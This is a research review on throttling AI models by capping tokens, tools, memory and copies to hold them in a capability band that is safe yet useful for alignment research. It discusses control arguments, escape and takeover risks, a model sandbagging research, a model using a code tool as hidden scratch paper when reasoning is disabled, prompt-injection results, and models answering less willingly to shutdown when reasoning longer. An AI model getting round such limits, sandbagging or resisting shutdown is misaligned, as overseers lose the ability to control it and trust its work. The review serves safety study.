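# Limiting inference compute and tool access to keep research AI useful and within safe capability

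## The band of safe and useful capability, and the argument for throttling

Throttling an AI model means limiting the resources it can use after training, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). A developer can cap how much text the model generates while it works, withhold tools such as a web browser, restrict what it can store and read back later, or limit how many copies run at once. One proposed use is in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A strong model could do much of this research, but it might also be able to cause a catastrophe. The hope is that throttling can suppress the second ability while preserving the first.

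Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes, which developers usually count in tokens. It matters more than it used to because the way developers improve models has changed. For most of the past decade, they relied mainly on larger training runs. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, they have gained more by letting models work for longer and training them to write out their reasoning. The report gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once said a sugar cube, while one that first wrote out some candidates (a pencil, a candle, a coffee bean) correctly chose the coffee bean.

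An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. The model at its centre only reads and writes tokens. The software around the model, called the scaffold, does everything else, including providing tools, storing notes and controlling when the model is called again. A scaffold can call a model thousands of times on one task, so a token budget (the most tokens a model may use) is ambiguous unless it is defined as covering either one call or the whole task.

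### The band and its edges

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls the target of such a scheme a "sweet spot". By his definition, AI systems in the sweet spot are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem, if people can get them to apply those capabilities. Given the countermeasures in place, any attempt by these systems to disempower humanity would also have at most a trivial chance of success.

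The band is similar to Carlsmith's idea. It is the range of capability in which an AI is useful for alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, given existing safeguards. The AI doesn't have to be useful for as many things, since Carlsmith also includes help with forecasting, cybersecurity and coordination between countries. But the limit on danger is stricter, because a catastrophe can be much less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

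The lower edge of the band depends on the research and is gradual rather than sharp. Carlsmith points out that AI systems already grade outputs during training, label the parts of neural networks and scan other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Automating the whole research process, from proposing and criticising an idea to running the experiment and interpreting the result, would take much more capability. A developer who wants help only with tasks like grading and labelling can therefore set the limits lower than one who wants to automate the whole process.

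The upper edge of the sweet spot depends on both the AI and the world around it. A model that could copy itself out of a badly secured data centre may be unable to escape a well secured one, so better countermeasures raise the edge, and Carlsmith notes that AI labour can help to build them. He also acknowledges that the sweet spot is frightening. Systems there may lack dangerous options only because the countermeasures work, and they are probably capable enough to speed up the development of still stronger AI if someone uses them that way. He calls the region beyond the edge the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people are relying on them to choose not to.

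Carlsmith describes some safety strategies as reaching the sweet spot, staying there as long as possible, drawing out the useful capabilities and doing a large amount of safety work with them, in the hope that things are much better afterwards. He associates this plan with the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, though he is not sure they would endorse his framing. He sees no decisive argument for concentrating restraint on the sweet spot, since earlier restraint might make later restraint easier. He also does not assume that anyone will be able to benefit from a sweet spot. There may not be one, because the capability to help arrives at the same time as the capability to take over, or even after it. It may be so narrow, relative to the speed of AI progress, that developers pass straight through. Or it may be wide enough, but people fail to get useful work out of the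 systems in it. He credits Catherine Brewer with the further worry that nobody will be able to tell when they are in it.

Throttling addresses some of these doubts but not others. Carlsmith wrote mainly about restraint in building stronger models, and on that account a developer who has already built one has left the sweet spot. Throttling offers a way back to it. If it works, the developer can hold a powerful model at a lower level of capability for as long as the limits stay on, so how long the band lasts no longer depends on progress in training. This directly answers the worry about speed. It does not help with the worry about elicitation, and it makes it somewhat harder to know whether a model is within the band, because the developer has to get several settings right as well as assess the model.

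Throttling might help with the first doubt, that no band exists, but only if capability has more than one dimension. Carlsmith draws capability as a single line with a useful point and a dangerous point marked on it. One reader objected beneath the essay that this is obviously an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith himself warns against thinking too much in terms of one-dimensional capability. If there were only one dimension and the dangerous point came first, throttling the model until it was safe would also make it useless. With several dimensions, a limit might reduce the skills needed for a catastrophe more than those needed for research. This could create a band of safe and useful capability that the unthrottled model lacked.

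### Effective capability

A model's effective capability is what it can achieve with a stated set of resources. We measure it as p(q | W, B, T, M, N), the probability that a system with weights W completes task q given a token budget B for the whole task, tools T, memory M and N copies. Throttling reduces effective capability by restricting one or more of B, T, M and N while keeping W fixed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models acquire reasoning in training, offers a useful way to describe capability in terms of such probabilities. It sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them under a limited computational budget. The model reliably solves tasks above a threshold δ, while tasks below a tiny threshold ε are effectively impossible for it. Results for tasks between the two thresholds vary widely from one attempt to the next. The paper studies how training changes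 these regions, but the scheme extends naturally to the effects of tools, memory and copies.

It also shows that the band is asymmetric. To be useful for research, a setting needs to put enough valuable tasks above δ, but to be safe, it needs to put every route to catastrophe below something like ε, because a model that fails at a catastrophic plan nineteen times in twenty is still unsafe. The unreliable region in between is a nuisance when the task is debugging an experiment, since the researcher can try again, but it is unacceptable when the task is escaping from a data centre. A developer who reports that throttling has made a model "unreliable" at dangerous tasks has therefore not yet shown that the model is in the band.

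Effective capability is different from what the same weights could do with unlimited resources. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or steering can bring out, from those that are absent and would take further training to acquire. Throttling does not make latent capabilities absent. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, similarly distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and they class controls placed around a deployed system as suppression by design. They do not think removal is easy either. Unlearning methods often leave traces from which the capability can return, so the alternatives to throttling are also imperfect.

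A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two relevant forms. In an intrinsic argument, the developer can claim that the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system is capable of serious harm but claims that something restricts it from using that capability. When a research model's weights are themselves beyond the band of safe capability, a safety case based on throttling has to be a control argument. The paper's example of a control argument also includes commitments that nobody will modify the system so that it can use the dangerous capability and that nobody will steal the weights. The commitment against theft matters for throttling because a token budget would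 not limit a thief who ran the weights on other computers.

Throttling limits a model's effective capability but doesn't change what the model is inclined to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Throttling addresses the first and third. A throttled model with bad aims still has them and may act on them within its limits, for instance by deliberately doing the research badly. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith treats restricting an AI's dangerous options as a separate project from shaping its motives, and he sees the main difficulty as strategies that humans would not have foreseen. A developer can test whether a throttled model is able to carry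 out a list of attacks, but the test won't cover attacks that the list's writers didn't think of.

### From stunting to inference caps

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into those that select its motives and those that limit what it can do. He called one of the limiting methods stunting. According to a summary of the chapter published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, his examples were running the AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory and limiting the data it can process. Too much stunting would make the AI just another piece of dumb software, but too little would let it overcome its handicaps. Bostrom was also unsure about restricting data, because people are poor judges of what a dataset implies. An AI confined to facts about peptide chemistry might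 still infer a great deal about the outside world.

Bostrom's dilemma is the problem of finding a band of capability that is both safe and useful. He presented it as a difficulty but did not show that it has no solution. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, makes two points that still hold up. The first is that stunting an AI mostly delays the danger, because even if the controlled AI does no harm, a less careful developer will sooner or later build one without the limits. The second is that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could help the world reach a more stable situation. Alignment research is an obvious way it could help, and the case for throttling largely rests on that.

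The guide also asks whether it is easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount when it has many separate capabilities at different levels. One reader, citing the effects of drugs on the brain, argued that it is easy to slow a whole mind down but hard to adjust one faculty without affecting the rest. Another thought that more capabilities gave a controller more places to intervene. Neither had any data, and in 2014 there was no general-purpose system to collect it from.

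Four years later, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, gave specific numbers for the proposal. They used "artificial stupidity" to mean restrictions that designers deliberately impose so that a machine does no better at a task than a human would. They surveyed estimates of human limits and recommended holding an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) at or below them. It should perform no more operations per second than a human brain, for which they cited an upper estimate of 10^17. Its short-term memory should hold two or three pointers into long-term storage. It should take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, as people do. They judged more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because a machine that could store the text of English Wikipedia, about 12 gigabytes compressed, would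 have a superhuman command of facts.

The storage figure no longer works for large language models. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes before it stores any notes, and much of what is in an encyclopedia is already spread through those weights. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed an AI built to resemble the human brain, and they acknowledged that their approach depended on this.

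Their other concessions have held up better. They noted that a cap on operations may not limit a machine's ability, because the brain may not use its operations efficiently and a machine with better algorithms could do more with fewer. An AI held to human speed could still think far better than a human. It might also be impossible to build a generally intelligent system under such heavy constraints, which is Bostrom's "too much" again. Their target was different from the band, since they wanted a machine no more able than an average person, which would be of little use in alignment research.

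Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has proposed making such limits law. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for a hard cap on the total computation that goes into any model's output, initially 10^27 operations, and another on how fast an AI system may compute while running, initially 10^20 operations per second. The chips would help enforce these limits. They could meter inference, so that a model stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence, or hold a model below a set speed.

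The cap on the rate is the part that resembles throttling, though it is much looser. By Aguirre's rule of thumb, 10^20 operations per second corresponds to something like 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it is a thousand times the estimate for the brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used. Aguirre describes compute as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and he means the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He says that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

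The capability that a given amount of compute provides also grows over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI systems, a cap left unchanged for five years would permit performance that had once required almost a hundred times as much computation. He concludes that a fixed limit would not be useful for very long. A fixed token budget inside a laboratory would have the same problem, but the laboratory could change it in an afternoon, while changing a treaty would take much longer.

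Policy proposals still cap inference less often than training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how useful such thresholds are when developers can also improve results by using more compute after training.

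### Which kind of superiority each limit touches

Trazzi and Yampolskiy took their point about quality from Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and vastly better. The distinction also helps with systems well below superintelligence, because each of the four limits acts on a different kind of advantage.

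Capping the number of copies limits collective advantage, and so does limiting the memory they share, because copies have to exchange results to work as a collective. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, notes that a collective gains most on tasks that its members can split up and do in parallel. A cap on copies should therefore reduce performance most on those tasks.

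Limiting the rate at which a model generates tokens mainly gives people more time to notice and respond. To lower what the model can achieve given enough time, a developer has to limit the total number of tokens. Suppose a task takes a model five million tokens. At 100 tokens per second the model finishes in about 14 hours, and at 10 tokens per second it finishes in nearly six days. If it is limited to one million tokens for the whole task, it does not finish unless it finds a shorter way.

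Quality is hard to limit by restricting compute. In 2018 it was reasonable to suppose that hardware limits would not affect it at all. Reasoning models have partly changed this, because some of the quality of their answers comes from tokens generated at the time of use, and a token limit removes that part. The rest comes from the weights, so a model that reaches the solution to a problem almost at once loses little under a tight limit. Stronger training may well produce more such models. Tools complicate things further, because a model with a code interpreter can hand a calculation to another program and use hardly any tokens on it.

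A developer has to consider limits on different resources together, because a model throttled on one may use another to make up for it. It might, for instance, keep notes so that ten short sessions do the work of one long one. *Superintelligence 5* describes a similar argument by Bostrom about the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality). In his account, they differ in direct reach, meaning that each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually bring about the others. A system with only an advantage in quality, for example, could design faster hardware or organise a large collective.

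### The argument in five premises

The argument for throttling is that a developer can get valuable alignment research from a model that would be too dangerous to run without limits. This is possible only if all of the following are true.

1. **The limits lower effective capability.** With fewer tokens, tools, memories or copies, the model fails at tasks that it would otherwise complete, including the ones that matter for a catastrophe.
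2. **Developers can find a setting inside the band.** Such a setting exists for the model in question, and measurement can identify it before a mistake becomes costly.
3. **The setting holds.** The model does not get around it, better scaffolds do not quietly raise what the same budget buys, no one runs stolen weights without it, and the developer does not loosen it under commercial pressure.
4. **Danger falls by more than usefulness.** The limits are selective: they take more from the model's ability to cause a catastrophe than from its ability to do research.
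5. **The remaining research is worth having.** It advances alignment by enough to justify keeping so capable a model in operation, and by more than the developer could get from an older, weaker model running without limits.

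## Limits on reasoning and total tokens

The argument's first premise is that limits lower effective capability. Whether this holds for compute depends on which limit a developer means. Four different settings have names like "effort" and "budget", and some of them do not set any maximum.

### Four kinds of limit

An effort setting adjusts how thoroughly a model works. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, depending on the model, and describes the setting as guiding how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the equivalent setting on Claude models, describes a trade-off between thoroughness and token efficiency. In a course for users, Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal" and says Claude tends to think more briefly and check less at lower effort. The setting changes what a model usually does, but it doesn't prevent a model at low effort from writing at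 length on a problem that seems to need it.

A cap on each call limits how many tokens the model may generate before it must return an answer. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes one version, a maximum for the reasoning that comes before the answer. Claude often leaves part of this allowance unused, especially when the allowance is above 32,000 tokens. It can also exceed the maximum when it reasons between uses of a tool, because the limit then becomes the whole context window (the text a model can take into account at once, here 200,000 tokens). A cap on each call does not limit the number of calls, so a scaffold that calls a model 500 times at 16,000 tokens a call allows it eight million tokens in total.

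A cap on the tokens used for the whole task is the B in the definition of effective capability, and it can be soft or hard. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a soft cap. The developer states a total for all the work in an agent's loop, and Claude regulates its own token use so that it can finish gracefully. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, describes a setting of this type as advisory, meaning that the model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens but no hard cap applies. A hard cap requires the scaffold to count the tokens itself and stop calling the model when the total runs out. It also matters which tokens the scaffold counts, because two developers who both report a budget of five million may mean very different amounts of reasoning. An agent usually rereads its history on every call, so 50 calls with a history of 100,000 tokens use five million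 tokens before counting anything the model writes.

A time limit is the easiest to impose, since the scaffold needs only a clock, but the number of tokens it allows depends on how fast the model runs. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a small model generating about 42 tokens per second on mathematics problems, and a copy with its weights stored less precisely generating about 69. A one-minute limit therefore allowed the original about 2,500 tokens and the faster copy about 4,150, and the faster copy could use the extra tokens to make up for some of the accuracy it lost to the lower precision. Anyone using a time limit has to revise it whenever the hardware or the serving software improves.

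### Making a model stop

The most direct way to cap reasoning within a call is budget forcing, which *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes. A reasoning model writes out its working and then its answer, with a marker between the two. The software running the model counts the tokens of working and, when they reach the budget, inserts the marker itself, followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. The same method can lengthen the reasoning. If the model is about to end its reasoning early, the software withholds the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. Wu and colleagues applied the method to open models at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

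Budget forcing is especially useful for throttling because it does not need the model's cooperation, but the software may cut the model off halfway through an argument. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, place budget forcing among the methods that follow a single line of reasoning. A model using such a method can recover from a mistaken starting idea only by correcting itself later, and a tight budget may end the reasoning before it does.

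The alternative is to train a model to obey a stated length. Balaji and colleagues added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each training prompt, with n chosen at random between 0 and 4,000. The reward combined a score for safe answers with a penalty for missing the requested length. A developer can then throttle the trained model with a sentence in the prompt, though the training itself is not throttling because it changes the weights. The researchers tested the models at four lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Scores on science and law-school questions rose steadily with length, while scores on competition mathematics levelled off above 2,048 tokens.

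Models without such training follow a requested length only loosely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked Claude models and several open ones to reason within stated budgets, and found that requested and actual lengths correlated only modestly. All the models wrote more when asked for more, though not in proportion. Those models are now more than a year old. A newer one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complies very well when asked not to reason at all. It used no reasoning tokens on any of 71,000 samples in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026.

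A model can still reason when its official reasoning is switched off. With its thinking disabled, Claude Opus 4.5 has used a Python tool as scratch paper on mathematics problems, filling its programs with long comments that computed nothing. A hard cap on all tokens across the task limits this kind of reasoning, but a cap on reasoning tokens does not. The hard cap is therefore the most important limit for throttling, and the other three are useful additions.

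### What a larger budget adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the most informative experiment on whole-task budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised budgets well above the usual levels to find out how far ordinary tests underestimate what models can do. Their results also give an estimate of how much capability a cap removes.

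The study tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). It used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (clinical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many disciplines). Each model attempted every task ten times, with a whole-task budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens and a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved. A separate model ended the attempt when three submissions in a row amounted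 to the same answer.

McFadyen and colleagues summarised the results as a capability curve, meaning success plotted against the tokens allowed. For attempt i, let s_i be its final score (1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, except on HealthBench, where it is the best partial score). Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Then

S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

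S_agg(t) = (1/N) Σ_i S_i(t)

The term 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 once attempt i has used κ_i tokens and 0 before that. Each attempt therefore contributes one upward step, and the curve is the average of these steps over the N attempts.

Under this formula, the curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts if the model later abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then moved away from them. Counting the best submission suits tasks like breaking into a computer, where the attacker can see that an attempt has worked, but it is too generous for research questions whose answers nobody can check. The formula also treats an attempt with a budget of one million tokens as if it were the first tenth of a ten-million-token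 attempt. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might plan their use more carefully and do better than the curve suggests.

The average gains from enlarging the budget were as follows. Where testers' usual budgets vary, the table gives the largest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
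| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Software engineering does respond to compute. The experiment was a weak test of this because the usual budgets on those two benchmarks are already large, and it less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the same programme of work, reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is the exception, because increasing its budget more than six hundredfold had almost no effect. A cap within that range would barely reduce performance.

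On FrontierMath, the average model solved about 62% of the tasks in a single attempt at the full budget. Cutting that budget by nine tenths would therefore remove a little under a fifth of its successes. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the average was about 42%, a cut to roughly an eightieth would remove a little over a quarter. These reductions support the first premise, but they are much too small to make a task effectively impossible, as the band's upper edge requires. To do that, a developer would have to cut well below the budgets that testers now consider normal. The FrontierMath estimate also rests on only twelve problems, and the margins of error on both gains are almost as large as the gains themselves.

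Whether a cap makes any difference depends on how steep the curve is at that point. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the largest budget they tried as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in percentage points, so g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. They treated anything under one point as a plateau. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens. So were all ten of the models that AISI had tested on 71 short hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens each. On HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000.

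On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 6% because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens. Once a model has stopped producing new ideas, taking away its remaining tokens doesn't reduce its performance.

McFadyen and colleagues separated newer models' progress into reach (which tasks a model can solve in at least two of its attempts), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Six of the benchmarks, including the hacking challenges, had enough tasks for this analysis. Reach improved on all six, reliability on five and efficiency on four, with the largest efficiency gain on the hacking challenges. Newer models also tend to gain more from very large budgets, so a cap can reduce their ability more in absolute terms. But they usually start succeeding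 at lower budgets too, so the same cap still leaves them with more ability than their predecessors.

### Checking the work

AISI explains these differences by suggesting that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. An agent that runs its program can see whether to keep trying or stop, but one that rereads its own medical advice may not find what is wrong with it. McFadyen and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that the benefit depends on whether a task gives the model productive ways to search, revise and verify.

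Their feedback experiment partially supports this view. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where models could run code, this feedback made no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the models could already do much of the checking themselves. SWE-Bench Pro fits less well, since feedback helped there even though the models could run code.

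Missing feedback can't fully explain the HealthBench results, because models got a partial score after each submission, which is more informative than right or wrong, and large budgets still hardly helped. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may depend mainly on what a model already knows, though they also mention that the automated grader or the scaffold may be at fault. If knowledge is the limit, a token cap won't suppress dangerous abilities that consist mostly of knowing something, since a model that has memorised a hazardous recipe can write it out in a few hundred tokens.

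A cap should have more effect on dangerous work that involves a long series of trials. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short hacking challenges only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. It estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Tokens and human time

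If longer tasks need more tokens, a developer could set a token cap to prevent tasks above a chosen length. AISI tested this relationship on 78 of its hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, it compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens. Because the comparison uses only the success with the fewest tokens, wasteful agents are unlikely to account for all of the increase.

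AISI describes the relationship between human time h and token count c as a power law, c(h) = a·h^k, where a is a constant and the fitted exponent k is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

Those two statements do not fit together. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an hour-long task should use 60 times as many tokens with an exponent of 1.0, and only about 18 times as many with 0.7. An increase from thousands of tokens to millions is a factor of about a thousand, which needs an exponent of about 1.7. An increase from millions to billions between an hour-long task and a 40-hour working week needs about 1.9. Setting the exponent at exactly 1.0 and the tokens for a one-minute task above 400,000 would make the statements agree,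 with an hour-long task using 25 million tokens and a week-long task one billion. But The Last Ones would then need around 500 million tokens, many times the 30 million at which AISI reports that completion became possible.

AISI's article lists the full analysis as forthcoming and does not give the constant a, so the reason for the mismatch is uncertain. The fit uses the successful attempt that took the fewest tokens on each task, while the plain-terms version may describe how many tokens agents ordinarily use. The plain-terms version may also draw on much longer tasks than the fit does. AISI mentions one test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. The testers' token limits could also have flattened the fitted line, because a task that needs 200 million tokens never appears as a success if every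 attempt stops at 50 million.

The difference matters for throttling because the longest task that fits within a budget B is proportional to B^(1/k). Cutting the budget to a tenth shortens that task by a factor of about 27 if k is 0.7, 10 if k is 1.0, and only about 4 if k is 1.7. AISI's separate estimates of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, point towards the weaker effect, since they rise only about sevenfold when the budget rises twentyfold. Until the full analysis settles the question, a cautious developer should assume that a tenfold cut shortens the longest reachable task by a factor of only about four.

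Even an exact exponent would describe only the average task. AISI stresses that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that it has tested the relationship only in hacking and software engineering. A step towards a catastrophe might take a person a week but a model unusually few tokens, and a cap based on the average would not stop the model from completing it.

### When longer reasoning does harm

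The first premise assumes that less compute means less ability, which is not always true. In their formal account of inference budgets, Hariri and colleagues note that a larger budget need not improve performance for every method. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which performance falls as the budget grows. Standard arithmetic tests did not show this effect, so they built their own tests.

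In one task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code added to the question. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with no reasoning. When it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probabilities, and to about 80% on those with code. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model some worked examples largely corrected this.

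Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked models directly for longer or shorter reasoning, and they also let models choose the length, then compared the shorter and longer of five responses to each question. On logic puzzles, the harm from longer reasoning was clearer and more consistent in the second comparison. That comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of a cap, since a model that has gone wrong early may write more because it is stuck, and stopping it sooner would not have given it the right answer. The direct requests are closer to throttling, and they gave mixed results on the puzzles. OpenAI's o3, for instance, showed no clear trend on most of them.

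A token cap is unlikely to make a model better at carrying out a catastrophe. The study used short tasks with a trap in them, whereas on AISI's long hacking tasks, models did better with more tokens. But the study shows that a developer can't assume a capped model is worse at everything, and should test it at the token budget it will have in use.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. Gema and colleagues also asked models questions such as how they felt about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. With a similar increase in reasoning, the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and the share for DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it expressed was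 real, and choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from resisting shutdown.

Other evidence suggests that short reasoning can make a model less safe. Wu and colleagues tested whether models would obey stray instructions hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. One open model, QwQ-32B, ignored them about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Balaji and colleagues also found that their models gave safer answers to harmful requests when they reasoned for longer. A research assistant spends much of its time reading papers, code and web pages that other people wrote. A very tight cap on reasoning may therefore make it easier for somebody else to hijack, even though the cap may also make it less able to cause harm through its own plans.

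### What remains without written reasoning

At the lowest reasoning setting, the model answers immediately, without the written working, or chain of thought, that normally comes first. No cap on reasoning tokens can reduce its ability on a single question below what it can do at this setting.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra remains surprisingly capable without chain-of-thought reasoning. The tests covered 37 benchmarks and told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply. The paper estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time under this limit would take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. AISI's estimate from mathematics alone was 30 minutes.

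This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. A straightforward fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified this. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so failure on very long ones is a reasonable guess. That is probably true, but the estimate still depends on how many imaginary benchmarks are added and how long their tasks are. Across the variations tried, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

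Astra's abilities also vary widely around the average. Without writing anything down, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of kenken, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. At an 80% success rate, the same adjusted fit gives a task length of only about a minute and a half. That would make it an unreliable research assistant, but the longer figures are what matter for the upper edge of the band.

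An online post by Subramani shows the limits of this ability more concretely, by testing Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on newly written questions that require several facts in sequence. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital furthest downstream on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the Danube was also left unnamed and described as the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five steps without writing out its reasoning, compared with two or three for Sol. A person who knew the facts could answer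 any of these questions in under two minutes, so the time-horizon figure overstates Astra's ability on problems of this kind.

Part of the improvement may come from Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a statement from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that extra passes may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but a larger model would have the same effect. On that view, the floor will keep rising with or without recurrent designs.

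Recurrence does create a problem for throttling. If an operator can change the number of passes per token after training, they can change inference compute without changing the token count, so two runs of a million tokens each could involve very different amounts of computation. Even ordinary tokens can support reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When the testers of Astra's time horizon added 500 meaningless counting numbers to each prompt, Astra's score on the competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, although it still wrote no reasoning. A cap on written tokens alone would miss those numbers, so the scaffold should also count the tokens the model reads.

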